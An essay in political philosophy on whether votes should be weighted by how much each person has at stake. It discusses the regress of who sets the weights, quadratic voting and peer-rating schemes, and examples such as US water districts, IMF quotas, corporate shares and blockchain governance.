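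Some people would defend this difference by arguing that it is worse for a government to drive people from their homes than to leave others without clean water, because the first is causing harm and the second is failing to help. That could justify giving existing residents more protection, but not protecting them whatever the consequences, and it would be a poor defence if the existing arrangement resulted from injustice. This is why Shapiro rejects the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal to give all minorities strong rights to contest decisions. He thinks such rights privilege the status quo unless they are limited to people whose basic interests are threatened.

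The bias also tends to help the already powerful. Boston Review (2025) argues that every checkpoint in a political system is in effect a veto, and that well-funded private interests are best placed to use it. The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg's study of supermajority rules, treats such rules as suspect in a democracy committed to voters' equal dignity. A rule requiring 60 per cent, for example, lets any 41 per cent block a change, even if they are protecting a tax break rather than a vital interest such as their homes.

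It would be better to let a veto lapse when blocking a decision would also damage other people's vital interests. Weighted voting could then decide, counting only vital interests. In the dam case, the villagers would have 1 million units and the people with contaminated wells would have 5 million, so the dam would go ahead. The city's 2 million small savings would not affect the result. Adding up stakes is much easier to accept here, because nobody loses a home for the sake of a cheaper bill. But even this rule would leave a thousand people homeless, and it does not specify what the others owe them.

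### Rights instead of votes

Legal rights can settle what people are owed before anyone votes. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, the political theorist Anna Stilz distinguishes a duty to give fair weight to everyone's important interests from a duty to give everyone influence over the decision. Stilz accepts the first duty but denies that it always requires a vote. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, and a joint electorate of 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians votes on whether to limit the pollution. If nearly all the Peruvians want to protect jobs at home, the Bolivians will lose. They might do better with an international commission that heard their case and allowed appeals but gave them no direct power over its decisions.

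Weighted voting partly answers this example. The Bolivians would win if the average Bolivian had more than three times as much at stake as the average Peruvian, even if every Peruvian voted selfishly. Stilz allows that some democratic mechanism might do better than a simple majority. But the dam example shows that weighting only changes how many people a large group needs to impose a serious harm on a small one, while a right against such harm applies regardless of the numbers.

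Stilz also points out that some people have a great deal at stake in a decision and still have no claim to a say. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than its students and faculty combined. If those applicants had been given votes on admissions, they could have admitted themselves. Stilz thinks justice forbids Harvard to reject people because of their race, religion or sex, but within such limits the choice belongs to the university. A significance threshold wouldn't exclude the applicants, since a university place can easily matter enough to pass it. Stilz extends the argument to the self-determination of political communities.

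In *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, Joseph Carens (2024), a political theorist best known for defending open borders, considers rich countries that might admit more temporary workers if those workers had fewer rights. Many workers would accept these terms, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything." Carens thinks they are entitled to certain rights anyway, so removing those rights should not be an option, no matter who takes part in the decision or what the workers agree to.

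This shows that a veto protects people only if they can afford to use it. If the villagers are poor enough, the city could buy their consent for much less than the valley is worth to them. A right to proper rehousing that they could not sign away would rule out that bargain. It would also improve the ballot, because the choice would be between no dam and a dam with rehousing. Suppose rehousing takes 0.45 units from each city dweller and makes up for 900 of the 1,000 units each villager would lose. The city would still win, by 1.1 million units to 100,000, but each villager would lose 100 units instead of 1,000. Rehousing is a much less adequate remedy if the villagers value the valley itself.

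Rights leave many questions open. They may forbid the government to flood a valley without rehousing its people, yet not determine which of three valleys it should flood or how much electricity is worth the disruption. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) separates who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. Rights mostly limit what decision-makers may choose. Someone still has to choose among the permitted options, and people with large stakes can reasonably want a share in that choice.

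They may also need power to make others respect their rights. After the Civil War, the United States amended its Constitution to abolish slavery, promise equal protection of the laws and forbid racial restrictions on voting. As Warren notes, the elected branches of government then failed to address civil rights for about a century. Activists could appeal to their constitutional rights, but these did little for them until they organised, changed public opinion and voting, and used the courts to challenge laws and practices that violated the Constitution.

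Stilz's commission has the same problem. If Peru appoints most of its members, or can ignore its rulings, the Bolivians' rights depend on Peruvian goodwill. Independent courts reduce this dependence but do not remove it, because governments choose judges, fund courts and enforce their rulings. Gould adds that to protect people's rights well, institutions must hear from them rather than imagine what they need. A hearing gives people less power than a vote, but it may reveal, for instance, that the replacement houses have no grazing land.

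So the villagers have reason to want both rights and votes. Their right to rehousing limits what the city can do to them, and their votes give politicians a reason to keep enforcing it. Weighting makes those votes far more useful, even though the villagers can't win alone. Suppose the dam is going ahead and the city wants to repeal the right to rehousing. Each villager has 900 units at stake and each city dweller has 0.45, so each side has 900,000 units in total. Weighted votes would produce a tie, which the villagers could break by persuading one city dweller. With equal votes, they would have to persuade 999,501 of the city's 2 million inhabitants.

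## Who decides how much each person has at stake

The villagers can tie with the city only if someone has already decided that each of them has 900 units at stake and each city dweller 0.45. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not say who should decide this. It matters who does, because setting the weights is itself a decision in which each villager has far more at stake than each city dweller. By the proportionality principle, the villagers should therefore have more power over it, which leads to a regress.

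1. Before people can hold a weighted vote, someone must set the weights.
2. The choice of weights can change the result, so people have stakes in that choice too.
3. Power over any decision should be in proportion to people's stakes in it.
4. So the choice of weights needs weights of its own, and someone must set those first.
5. The same is true of every earlier choice, so nobody could ever hold the first vote.

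### Whelan's argument about who the people are

The political theorist Frederick Whelan made a similar argument about membership in 1983, quoted at length in Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004). If the people affected by a decision should make it, someone must first decide who is affected. Presumably the people affected by that earlier decision should make it too, but then someone must first decide who they are, and so on. Whelan saw this as a regression "from which no procedural escape is possible". He concluded that democracy cannot settle its own boundaries, and hoped that admitting this would moderate some of the claims people make for democracy.

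Leaving someone out of a vote amounts to giving them a weight of zero, so Whelan's problem is a special case of the problem of weights. The general problem is harder because including everybody, which Arrhenius remarks is an obvious way to end Whelan's regress, settles only who votes. A worldwide electorate would still have to decide how much each vote should count.

Arrhenius's main reply does apply to weights too. He denies that anyone needs to vote on who is affected, because the answer depends on a theory of people's interests and on evidence about what each policy would do. Similarly, utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but they don't use that principle to decide what well-being is. How much a villager has at stake in the dam doesn't depend on a vote either. For Arrhenius, the all-affected principle is an ideal for judging procedures, and an ideal can be correct even if nobody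 could use it as a procedure.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reject the requirement that every decision behind a democratic decision also be democratic. In their example, a monarch who is about to resign lays down fair rules for debate and voting. The people who then use those rules make democratic decisions, even if they would have voted against the rules beforehand. Every democracy has undemocratic decisions in its past, so if the requirement were correct, nobody would ever have made a democratic decision. *The Logic of Legitimacy* (2010) traces similar paradoxes about constitutions to a particular view of how normative standards work, rather than to any specific account of legitimacy, such as consent.

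Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson would settle who belongs to the demos by looking at what makes democracy valuable, rather than through an endless chain of votes. If democracy is valuable because it lets people influence what affects them, the demos should include the people affected. If it is valuable because it lets people who share a society relate as equals, as Kolodny holds, then people who have no dealings with each other need not vote together. One could derive weights in the same way, but people who disagree about why democracy is valuable would derive different ones.

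These replies do answer the logical regress, since weights can match people's stakes even if nobody chose them by a weighted vote.

### Why the practical danger remains

Someone still has to set the weights. In a passage that Goodin quotes in Bowman's volume, Whelan concedes that even a community with impeccable procedures owes its results partly to the "inescapably undemocratic decisions" that first defined it. Whoever sets the weights can have much more control over the results than those decisions do. Unless a vote is unanimous, either side can win under some set of weights. In the original vote on the dam, which the villagers lost by 2 to 1, an official could have stopped the dam without changing anyone's vote by putting each villager's stake at 2,001 units instead of 1,000.

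Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, weighted majority rule is no easier to manipulate than simple majority rule, because in a choice between two options nobody can do better than to vote for the one they prefer. People who want to cheat therefore have to do it before the weights are fixed.

A solution to the regress should not depend on any earlier weights, and it should be hard for people with an interest in the result to exploit. The first requirement is much easier to meet than the second.

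### Experts and courts

Flanigan and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that some information about stakes is available. Experts could supply part of it, since hydrologists can estimate how deep the water would be and economists can estimate what the city would save on electricity. But neither estimate shows how many units a village is worth to the people who live there.

Schaffer (2011) argues in *The boundaries of transnational democracy* that deciding what it means to be affected is highly political, because it depends on a disputable theory of interests. He cites a disagreement about abortion, in which the political theorist Iris Marion Young held that women alone should control policy on reproductive rights. Brian Barry replied that calling the issue "reproductive rights" already assumes that abortion is entirely about a woman's control of her fertility, which is what the two sides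 dispute. In Barry's view, everyone may take a position on whether an issue affects only one group. A panel would be taking a side on Young's claim whether it gave women all the weight or gave men and women equal weight.

Courts have some advantages over panels because they hear both sides, publish reasons and allow appeals. They have also occasionally approved votes in proportion to land, though they are probably better at striking down a biased figure than at producing a correct one. Whether a panel or a court decides, the regress ends because someone has the authority to end it, so the villagers' protection depends on who appoints the experts or judges. If an elected government appoints them, the city's 2 million voters have most of the influence over who is chosen.

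### Residence and other fixed proxies

A law could instead tie the weight of each person's vote to facts that are easy to check. For instance, everyone who lives below the planned waterline of a dam might get ten votes on whether to build it, and everyone else one. Exaggerating their stakes would then gain people nothing, because their votes would depend on where they live. People could still buy huts in the valley to gain votes, but that would cost them more than exaggerating.

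This makes votes match stakes less accurately. With ten votes each, the villagers would have 10,000 votes against the city's 2 million, although each villager has a thousand times as much at stake as a city dweller. An absentee landlord who owned half the valley would get only as many votes as someone in the next country.

States already use residence as a rough proxy for stakes, and it fails badly when effects cross borders. Arrhenius imagines that the United States wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. It could test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. In a referendum of American citizens, most would vote for the border. If only residents of the state count, the border test is better than the Nevada test, because the people it harms have a weight of zero. A proxy based on wind forecasts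 would give the Mexicans most of the weight, but American voters would have little reason to adopt it once they knew where the tests might take place.

### A constitution written before anyone knows their stakes

One possible response to that difficulty is to choose the proxy early. If people had to agree on a formula before knowing what they would have at stake, as in Berndt Rasmussen's version of Rae's argument, none of them could tilt it in their own favour. They would also need no weights when choosing the formula, since they would all have the same prospects.

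This cannot work fully because real people know too much about their own circumstances. A family that has farmed a river valley for a century knows that it is more likely to face a dam than a family in a tower block. A country could reduce the problem by adopting a formula for all future dams before anyone had surveyed a site, or by waiting twenty years before a new formula took effect. But a more general formula leaves more to interpretation. "Votes in proportion to expected loss" might win wide agreement, but an official would still have to estimate each person's loss after everyone knew which valley was at risk.

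### Declaring one's own stakes under a budget

People usually know more about their own stakes than officials do, so one could ask them. But if people give up nothing by declaring a larger stake, everyone with a preference has reason to declare an enormous one. A budget of influence prevents this by making people give up influence on one issue to gain it on another.

Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl briefly mention storable votes in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*. These let people save votes from one meeting for a later one. Suppose A, B and C each receive one vote at each of three meetings, and A has 10 units at stake at the third meeting and 1 unit at each of the others. If A saves the first two votes and casts all three at the end, A beats B and C, who both oppose A, by 3 to 2. But if C has also saved a vote, the result is a tie. People therefore have to guess how many votes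 others are saving, and someone with a lot at stake in a decision they can't win does better to use their votes on a closer one that matters less to them. The number of votes they cast then reflects their chance of winning as well as their stake.

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes with a fixed budget of credits, and the cost is the square of the number of votes they cast on an issue. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four.

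Because casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, people have a reason to spread their votes in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a person has 4 units at stake in one issue and 3 in another, and each vote is equally likely to matter on either. If they could divide ten ordinary votes between the issues, they would put all ten on the first. With 100 credits, they do best to cast eight votes on the first and six on the second, which uses all their credits (64 + 36) and matches the 4 to 3 ratio of their stakes.

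But a person with 40 and 30 units at stake would also cast eight and six votes. A budget shows how one person's stakes compare with each other, but not with anyone else's. Immorlica and colleagues hold that it is generally impossible to find out the absolute scale of people's interests without payments in money. Suppose the only issue besides the dam is a bus timetable. A villager with nothing at stake in the buses casts ten votes on the dam. A city dweller with 1 unit at stake in each issue casts about seven votes on each. The villager has a thousand times as much at stake in the dam, but only about 1.4 times as many votes. The ratio of votes would reach a thousand only if the city dweller had equal stakes in a million issues.

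Immorlica and colleagues propose a refinement in which everyone may impose the same total cost on everyone else. For decisions that are matters of degree, such as tax rates, each person's budget takes this form:

*q*₁*δ*₁² + *q*₂*δ*₂² + … + *q*ₘ*δ*ₘ² ≤ *γ*

Here *δ* is how far the person moves the outcome on an issue, *q* is how much society cares about that issue, and *γ* is the same for everyone. If society cares four times as much about one issue as about another, the same budget moves the outcome on the first issue half as far. Immorlica and colleagues prove that some outcome gives everyone equal power in this sense, under certain assumptions about people's preferences and in a very large population. They leave open whether people would report honestly. When there is only one issue, the outcome is the median of what people want, so someone who cares intensely has no more influence than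 someone who hardly cares.

Budgets end the regress by giving everyone the same amount to spend, which is Goodin and Tanasoca's equal quantum again. They also create new ways to manipulate the vote. One person who spends 100 credits on an issue gets ten votes, but four people who spend 25 each get twenty between them, so organised groups and people with false identities gain an advantage. Whoever writes the agenda could also weaken the villagers by putting three other threats to them on the same ballot. If the villagers split their credits evenly, they would each have five votes on the dam instead of ten.

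### Letting people rate one another

The remaining possibility is to let the members of a group set each other's weights. Suppose A, B and C each propose how to divide the voting weight. The group averages the three proposals equally, then averages them again using the weights it has just found, and so on.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposes | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| B proposes | 30 | 50 | 20 |
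| C proposes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Equal average | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Second average | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Third average | 56.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Final shares | 60 | 20 | 20 |

A's share settles at 60 per cent because giving A's proposal 60 per cent of the weight and the others' 40 per cent gives A 60 per cent again (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60). The regress ends there whatever weights the group starts with. If B had all the weight at first, A's share would go from 0 to 30, 45 and 52.5, and still settle at 60.

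The method rewards whoever claims most. B and C each think A should have 30 per cent, but A gets 60 per cent by claiming 80. If A had claimed 50 per cent, as B and C each do for themselves, A would have ended with 37.5. A claim of 90 would have given A 75, and a claim of 100 would have given A everything, because B and C would keep passing weight to A and A would pass none back. If all three claim 100 per cent, no weight moves, so the final shares are the starting weights.

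The group could ignore what people say about their own stakes. If each person's remaining points were divided in the same proportions as before, A would settle at 37.5 per cent and B and C at 31.25 each. But this version can never give anyone more than half the weight, even someone with 10 of the 12 units at stake. It also encourages alliances, because A would end up with nothing if B and C each gave all their points to the other.

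### A two-stage vote

Heyd and Segal (2002), in *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*, developed a version of peer rating with a single round of averaging. Voters first assign weights to categories of citizens on a particular issue, then vote on the issue. The weights can reflect knowledge or moral standing as well as stakes. On abortion, for example, some voters might give more weight to women, others to theologians or physicians, and others might weight everyone equally.

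Heyd and Segal first ask what it means for one person to hold a view about weights. They imagine the person ranking possible groups of citizens by how suitable each would be to decide for everyone, and assume the following.

- Enlarging or shrinking two groups in the same proportion does not change which one the person prefers, and the same is true of the sets of people left out.
- If two groups contain equally many people of one type, changing that number equally in both does not change the preference.
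- Preferences do not jump suddenly when groups change slightly.
- The person would rather have everyone decide than no one.

With more than three types of people, these conditions imply that the person ranks groups as if each type had a fixed weight per member. If adding people always makes a group more suitable, no weight is negative. Heyd and Segal scale the weights so that the average citizen has a weight of 1. If clergy are 10 per cent of the population and lay men and lay women 45 per cent each, someone might give clergy a weight of 1, lay men 2/3 and lay women 4/3.

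The rule for combining everyone's views must meet two more conditions. The result must depend only on how many people propose each weight, not on who proposes it. And if everyone multiplies their proposed weight for a type by the same number, its final weight must be multiplied by that number too. Heyd and Segal prove that, again with more than three types, the only rule that satisfies both conditions is to give each type the simple average of the weights everyone proposes for it.

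The theorem requires that it not matter who proposes a weight. This condition is one person, one vote applied to the first stage, so the theorem assumes that the first stage should be equal and does not show it. Heyd and Segal accept that voting "cannot be fully reflexive" and that people must take some rules as given.

Their example has a minority of 20 per cent, who will all vote yes, and a majority of 80 per cent, who will all vote no. The whole minority and a quarter of the majority propose a weight of 5 for each minority member and 0 for everyone else. The other 60 per cent of the population propose 2.4 for each minority member and 0.65 for everyone else. Averaging the proposals gives weights of 3.44 and 0.39, so yes wins with 68.8 per cent of the total weight. If people instead voted once, each for the side that would win under their own proposed weights, no would win by 60 to 40.

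This result depends on the goodwill of the 60 per cent, who lose the vote. They proposed giving the minority 48 per cent of the total weight. If they had proposed less than about 17 per cent, the no side would have won. Heyd and Segal largely set strategic voting aside, though they expect ruling out negative weights to reduce it.

The example also has only two types of people, a case the theorem doesn't cover. With two types, taking the median proposal instead of the average satisfies both conditions, and the no side then wins by 52 to 48. The median is also harder to manipulate, since a minority member who proposes 5 has no more effect than one who proposes 2.5. With more types, however, the medians usually don't add up to 100 per cent. For A, B and C they are 30, 20 and 20, and scaling them up to total 100 would give A about 43 per cent, so A would still gain from an extravagant claim.

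Heyd and Segal present the scheme as an idealised model, not a proposal for electoral reform, partly because sorting citizens into categories could stigmatise them. They would not use it to elect representatives, who hold power over many issues at once.

### Whether equal votes face the same regress

A defender of weighting can reply that equal votes are weights too. Somebody had to choose them, and people with a great deal at stake might have objected. People with equal votes also might not keep them equal, since a majority could vote to give its own members two votes each. If the regress refuted weighted voting, it would also refute one person, one vote.

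This reply is correct about the logical regress, but it does not remove the practical danger. In an equal vote, anyone can check whether each ballot counted once, without a theory of interests or an estimate of anyone's losses. Officials can still manipulate an equal vote by choosing who votes, as the dispute over Stockholm's congestion charge shows, but weights would give them a second way to manipulate the result. Suppose everyone has the same amount at stake and a proposal has 55 per cent support. An official who overstated its opponents' stakes by a quarter would defeat it, and few people could prove that the estimate was wrong.

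When stakes are very unequal, equal votes can do more harm than a biased official. In the Cambridge housing example, an official could understate the renters' stakes by a factor of 10 and still get the right result, whereas equal votes understate them by a factor of 100. The case for letting someone set weights is therefore strongest where stakes differ so much that even a hostile official would struggle to hide the difference.

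## Institutions that already weight votes

Several institutions already give some members more votes than others on the ground that they have more at stake. These institutions count land or money rather than trying to measure how much better or worse off a decision would leave anyone.

| Institution | What votes depend on | Who can change the rule | Who has a stake but few votes or none |
|---|---|---|---|
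| Some US water districts | Value or area of land | The state legislature | Residents without land, tenant farmers, electricity customers |
| International Monetary Fund | Mainly each country's financial contribution | Members with 85 per cent of the votes | Poor countries that borrow |
| Companies | Shares | Usually the shareholders | Employees and neighbours |
| Some blockchains | Tokens | Often the token holders | People with few tokens |

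### Votes by the value of land

The U.S. Supreme Court has required equal votes in state legislative elections since 1964, and it later extended the rule to counties and school boards. But in 1968 the Court left open whether a body with a narrow purpose could give "greater influence to the citizens most affected" by its work, an idea close to the proportionality principle. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), the Court ruled that such a body could do so.

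The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District covered 193,000 acres of farmland in California. It had 77 residents, 18 of them children, and four companies farmed 85 per cent of the land. Landowners, including companies and people who lived elsewhere, elected the board. Each had one vote for every $100, or part of $100, of their land's assessed value. The J. G. Boswell Company owned about 61,700 acres, roughly 32 per cent of the district, and had 37,825 votes. Some small landowners had one vote each, and tenant farmers and residents without land had none.

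The Court upheld these rules by six to three, mainly because landowners paid all the district's costs. One project cost $13.26 an acre, so Boswell had to pay $817,685, while three small landowners with under four acres between them had to pay $46 in total. The votes were roughly proportional to these payments. The small landowners had one vote for about every $15 they paid, and Boswell had one for about every $22.

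But the district's decisions affected more than people's bills. In his dissent, Justice William Douglas described a 1969 flood that covered 88,000 acres of the district. The nearby Buena Vista basin had taken in floodwater and protected the district in 1952, but in 1969 the board voted 6 to 4 to shelve a motion to divert the water there. According to Douglas, Boswell dominated the board and had a long lease on farmland in the basin, where the water would have interfered with the next season's crops. A resident named Ellison, who had no vote because he owned no farmland, lived 15½ feet below the crest of the flood.

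If Douglas was right, Boswell got its votes from land inside the district and used them to protect crops outside it. Ellison had a vital interest in where the floodwater went, but no vote. Land value may be a good measure of someone's stake in an irrigation canal funded by charges on every acre, but it is a poor measure of their stake in where a flood goes.

The majority accepted that the district's work might affect residents, but replied that this argument for giving them a vote "proves too much". Farmers pass on the cost of water to their customers, so by the same reasoning shoppers in distant cities would also deserve a vote. This is the objection that the all-affected principle has no limit. If votes had been proportional to stakes, each shopper's vote would have had almost no weight, while Ellison's would have had a good deal.

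The Court had other reasons for excluding tenants. Large landowners could have created friendly voters by giving short leases to loyal employees. Election officials also worked from tax lists, which showed who owned land but not who rented it. The Court added that a tenant who wanted a vote could negotiate for the landlord's vote as part of the lease, although a tenant in a weak position might not get it.

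The district's one good safeguard was that a new project needed a majority of the landowners as well as a majority of the votes. The 190 smallest landowners, with only 2.34 per cent of the land, could therefore block one. This protected people who paid a little from people who paid a lot, but it didn't apply to board elections or protect people who owned no land.

### Votes that outlast the payments

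The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ball v. James* (1981) concerned a much larger district, the Salt River Project, which delivered water to the owners of 236,000 acres in central Arizona and sold electricity to help pay for it. Almost half the state's population lived in its territory, which included much of Phoenix. Landowners elected most of the board with one vote per acre, and residents without land had no vote.

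The Court upheld this arrangement too, by five to four. The majority reasoned that people who bought electricity were simply customers of a business. Only the landowners had put up capital for the project or pledged their land as security for its debts.

Justice Byron White replied in dissent that the customers were now paying for the landowners' water. In the year to April 1980, electricity provided 98 per cent of the district's operating income of about $450 million. Over an earlier ten-year period, electricity revenue had covered about 83 per cent of the cost of the water system. The landowners' association had last charged its members an assessment in 1951. The district also set its own prices, while a state commission regulated those of private utilities.

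The subsidy to the water system averaged about $10 million a year. That is about $42 for each of the district's 240,000 electricity customers, and also about $42 for each of its 236,000 acres. The average customer therefore lost roughly as much from the subsidy as the owner of one acre gained, but only the owner had a vote. If stakes were measured in money, customers and landowners would each have had half the total stake in whether the subsidy continued, because a subsidy takes as much from one group as it gives to the other.

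The landowners had fought from the start for votes in proportion to their land. Under an Arizona law of 1922, they could have formed a public district and borrowed more cheaply, but each landowner would have had one vote, whatever the size of their land. This was partly why many of them opposed forming a district. In 1936 the legislature changed the law at their association's request, and they formed the district the next year.

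The legislature later reduced some of the power it had given larger landowners. In 1969 it gave fractional votes to people who owned less than an acre, and in 1976 it added four board members to the existing ten, with the new members elected by one vote per landowner. Neither reform gave a vote to anyone without land. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, considered the legislature's control decisive. Arizonans elected it with equal votes, so people without land could use those votes to change the district's rules. Giving an equally elected legislature control over the rules is a sensible way to stop people with more votes from protecting their advantage forever.

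### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota that determines how much it must contribute, guides how much it may borrow, and largely determines its votes (IMF, 2026). A country gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

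Ethiopia, which is borrowing from the International Monetary Fund under a four-year programme, has 4,459 votes in the Fund, or 0.09 per cent of the total (Yaregal 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). About a third of them are basic votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, roughly 180 times Ethiopia's share.

Members negotiate their quotas, using a formula agreed in 2008 as a guide. It gives half the weight to the size of a country's economy, 30 per cent to its trade and other international payments, 15 per cent to how much its international receipts and capital flows vary, and 5 per cent to its reserves. It then slightly reduces the differences between countries.

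Variability comes closest to measuring a borrower's stake, because countries with unstable earnings are more likely to need to borrow. But the formula uses the absolute size of the swings, so a proportionally small swing in a huge economy can count for more than a ruinous one in a small economy. Comparing the swings with national income might be better. It would still leave out much of a borrower's stake, since IMF loans often come with conditions on taxes and public spending that affect people's lives for years.

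Changing quotas, and therefore voting weights, requires 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about a sixth of them, which leaves all the other members together with only about 83.5 per cent, so it can block any change on its own.

In the latest reform, in December 2023, the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas that left each country's share unchanged. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the United States would therefore keep its veto and no country would gain power relative to the others. Many members would have supported changing the shares too, according to Context.ph. Instead, the plan gave the IMF's Executive Board until June 2025 to work on possible approaches to this, including a new formula.

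In April 2026 the Board considered guiding principles, which do not include a new formula. Under these principles, quotas should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy and protect the shares of the poorest members, while "avoiding excessive change" for any country in a single review. That last condition helps countries whose share is too large keep most of it for a long time.

Even the increase that left shares unchanged has been delayed. It needs the consent of the United States, which had not given it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). In May, the IMF extended the deadline again, this time to 15 November. In September, finance ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, India and Brazil, again asked for a stronger voice, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*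 (2026). A month later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the IMF already had enough resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

Another possibility is to give more weight to membership itself. A Boston University report by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques examines restoring basic votes from about 5.5 per cent of all votes to their original level of about 11 per cent. This would raise Ethiopia's share from 0.09 to about 0.11 per cent and lower the American share to about 15.5 per cent, just enough for the United States to keep its veto.

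### Shares and tokens

Shareholders usually get one vote per share. Delaware law makes this the default but allows companies to choose another rule (Miller, 2021, *Voting in corporations*). In the early nineteenth century, shareholders often had one vote each, however many shares they owned. Some companies now limit the votes of large shareholders, while others give extra votes to their founders' shares.

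Among shareholders, one share, one vote matches votes to financial stakes well. Someone with 2 per cent of the shares receives 2 per cent of the dividends and has 2 per cent of the votes. Votes no longer match stakes once we include everyone else the company affects. Suppose closing a factory would raise a company's value by €10 million but cost each of its 200 employees €60,000, or €12 million altogether. The employees have more at stake in total, but the shareholders and the board they elect make the decision.

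Miller defends the rule because it prevents manipulation. If votes were proportional to the square root of holdings, a large shareholder could gain votes by dividing the shares among many holding companies, just as people could use false identities to gain votes under quadratic voting. If large holdings instead carried more votes per share, small shareholders could gain votes by pooling their shares in a single holding company. Miller proves that a rule is safe from both tricks only if the result depends solely on the proportions of shares for and against.

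Shareholders were splitting their stock among several holders to gain votes as early as the eighteenth century. In 1767 the British Parliament tried to stop them by requiring people to hold stock for six months before they could vote. This tactic works because shares can easily change hands. A villager who stands to lose a home can't split that stake among holding companies, so Miller's argument doesn't show that votes should be exactly proportional to stakes of every kind.

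Founders' shares show that votes can be far out of proportion even to financial stakes. If a founder keeps 10 per cent of a company's shares, and each carries ten votes while other shares carry one, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else. The founder then controls the company with a tenth of the investment and can usually block any proposal to remove the extra votes.

Blockchains that allocate votes in proportion to tokens have a similar problem, even without special shares. Zhang and colleagues study Project Catalyst, which funds proposals connected with the Cardano blockchain. In one funding round, the largest registered holding was about 182 million tokens, roughly 50,000 times the median. More than 1,600 proposals competed, and a proposal needed only about 7 per cent of the voting weight to win funding, so a single large holder could often decide whether a proposal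 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' own research won funding in that round with 92 per cent of its votes from one holder. Large holders did not control every result, though, as another project won with over 500 million votes and no support from the largest holder.

To compare power with holdings, Zhang and colleagues calculate how often one user's vote would change the result, across every way the other users could vote. In one of their examples, five users hold 1, 9, 10, 20 and 60 per cent of the tokens. Under majority rule with votes proportional to holdings, the largest holder has all the power. If votes follow the square root of holdings instead, the largest holder changes the result in 75 per cent of cases, the three middle users in 25 per cent each, and the smallest user never. But the largest holder could raise their figure to 87.5 per cent by splitting the tokens between two accounts.

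Zhang and colleagues prove that no way of setting the weights makes power proportional to holdings in every case. In their simulations of groups of 30 to 80 users, power matched holdings less closely when holdings were as unequal as in Project Catalyst than when they were more even. The match was closest when a proposal needed about half the total weight to pass, and worse at a threshold of 7 per cent. The mismatch between power and holdings among Catalyst's roughly 7,000 actual voters could be larger or smaller than in the simulated groups.

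### Whether contributors would stay away

Land and money are popular substitutes for stakes partly because they are easy to count. The Tulare district could take its list of voters from tax records, and the IMF wants its quota formula to rely on "widely available data". But ease of counting can't be the whole explanation, because a surveyor could have measured how far Ellison's house lay below the flood level about as easily as an assessor could value Boswell's fields.

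A stronger explanation is that these institutions need money from people who could refuse to provide it. In the Salyer case, the Court thought California could reasonably have concluded that landowners would not risk their land for the district's debts unless they had a "dominant voice" in running it. In the Salt River case, both sides agreed that the landowners might never have pledged their land without a special say. Rich countries might likewise refuse to fund the IMF if its borrowers controlled it, and few investors would buy shares in a company if its employees could outvote them.

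This defence has force. If the Tulare landowners had stayed out, there might have been no district to build levees, and Ellison might have been worse off than he was in a district where he had no vote. Contributors also have a stake, because they can lose what they put in.

But the defence justifies only as much extra weight as it takes to persuade contributors to join. The Tulare district had 59 adult residents. If each had received 100 votes, their combined 5,900 would have been less than a sixth of Boswell's total. The landowners would still have dominated, and the residents could have influenced a close election. White criticised the majority in the Salt River case for ignoring such compromises and approving "total exclusion".

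The defence also weakens over time. The Salt River landowners needed a reason to pledge their land in the early twentieth century, but by 1980 electricity customers were paying most of the bills. If contributions are the reason for unequal votes, the votes should change when the contributions do. That is difficult when those with the most votes must approve the change, as they must at the IMF and in most companies.

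The most serious problem is that the less a member needs the institution, the stronger its threat to stay away. The United States can do without IMF loans, so it can make its money conditional on keeping a veto, while Ethiopia needs the loans and has to accept the rules as they are. Weighting votes by contributions can therefore give the most power to the members who need the institution least, and the least power to those who depend on it.

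## Separate constituencies for separate issues

Water districts, companies and the IMF give some members more votes than others. Another way to match influence to stakes is to keep votes equal but change who votes. Each issue then has its own constituency, the people who vote or have representatives on it. Parents vote on the school and fishermen on the catch, and neither group votes on the other's question.

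Separate constituencies approximate proportional voice with only two weights, a weight of one for people with enough at stake and zero for everyone else. This works well in Angell and Huseby's example of three people and three proposals. If each person alone voted on the proposal that matters most to them, all three would pass, and nobody would have to calculate a weight.

### Local government and subsidiarity

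Local government is a familiar form of this idea. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a decision belongs at the lowest level that covers the people it affects. A town would run its own parks, while countries that share a river would regulate its pollution together.

Dahl thought the wish to match people's influence over a decision to its effects on them helped explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 political units, and why the people of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government, as Fung and Gray report. Many such units deal with only one subject. Warren lists school districts, transport authorities, irrigation districts and a commission for the Great Lakes waters that the United States and Canada share.

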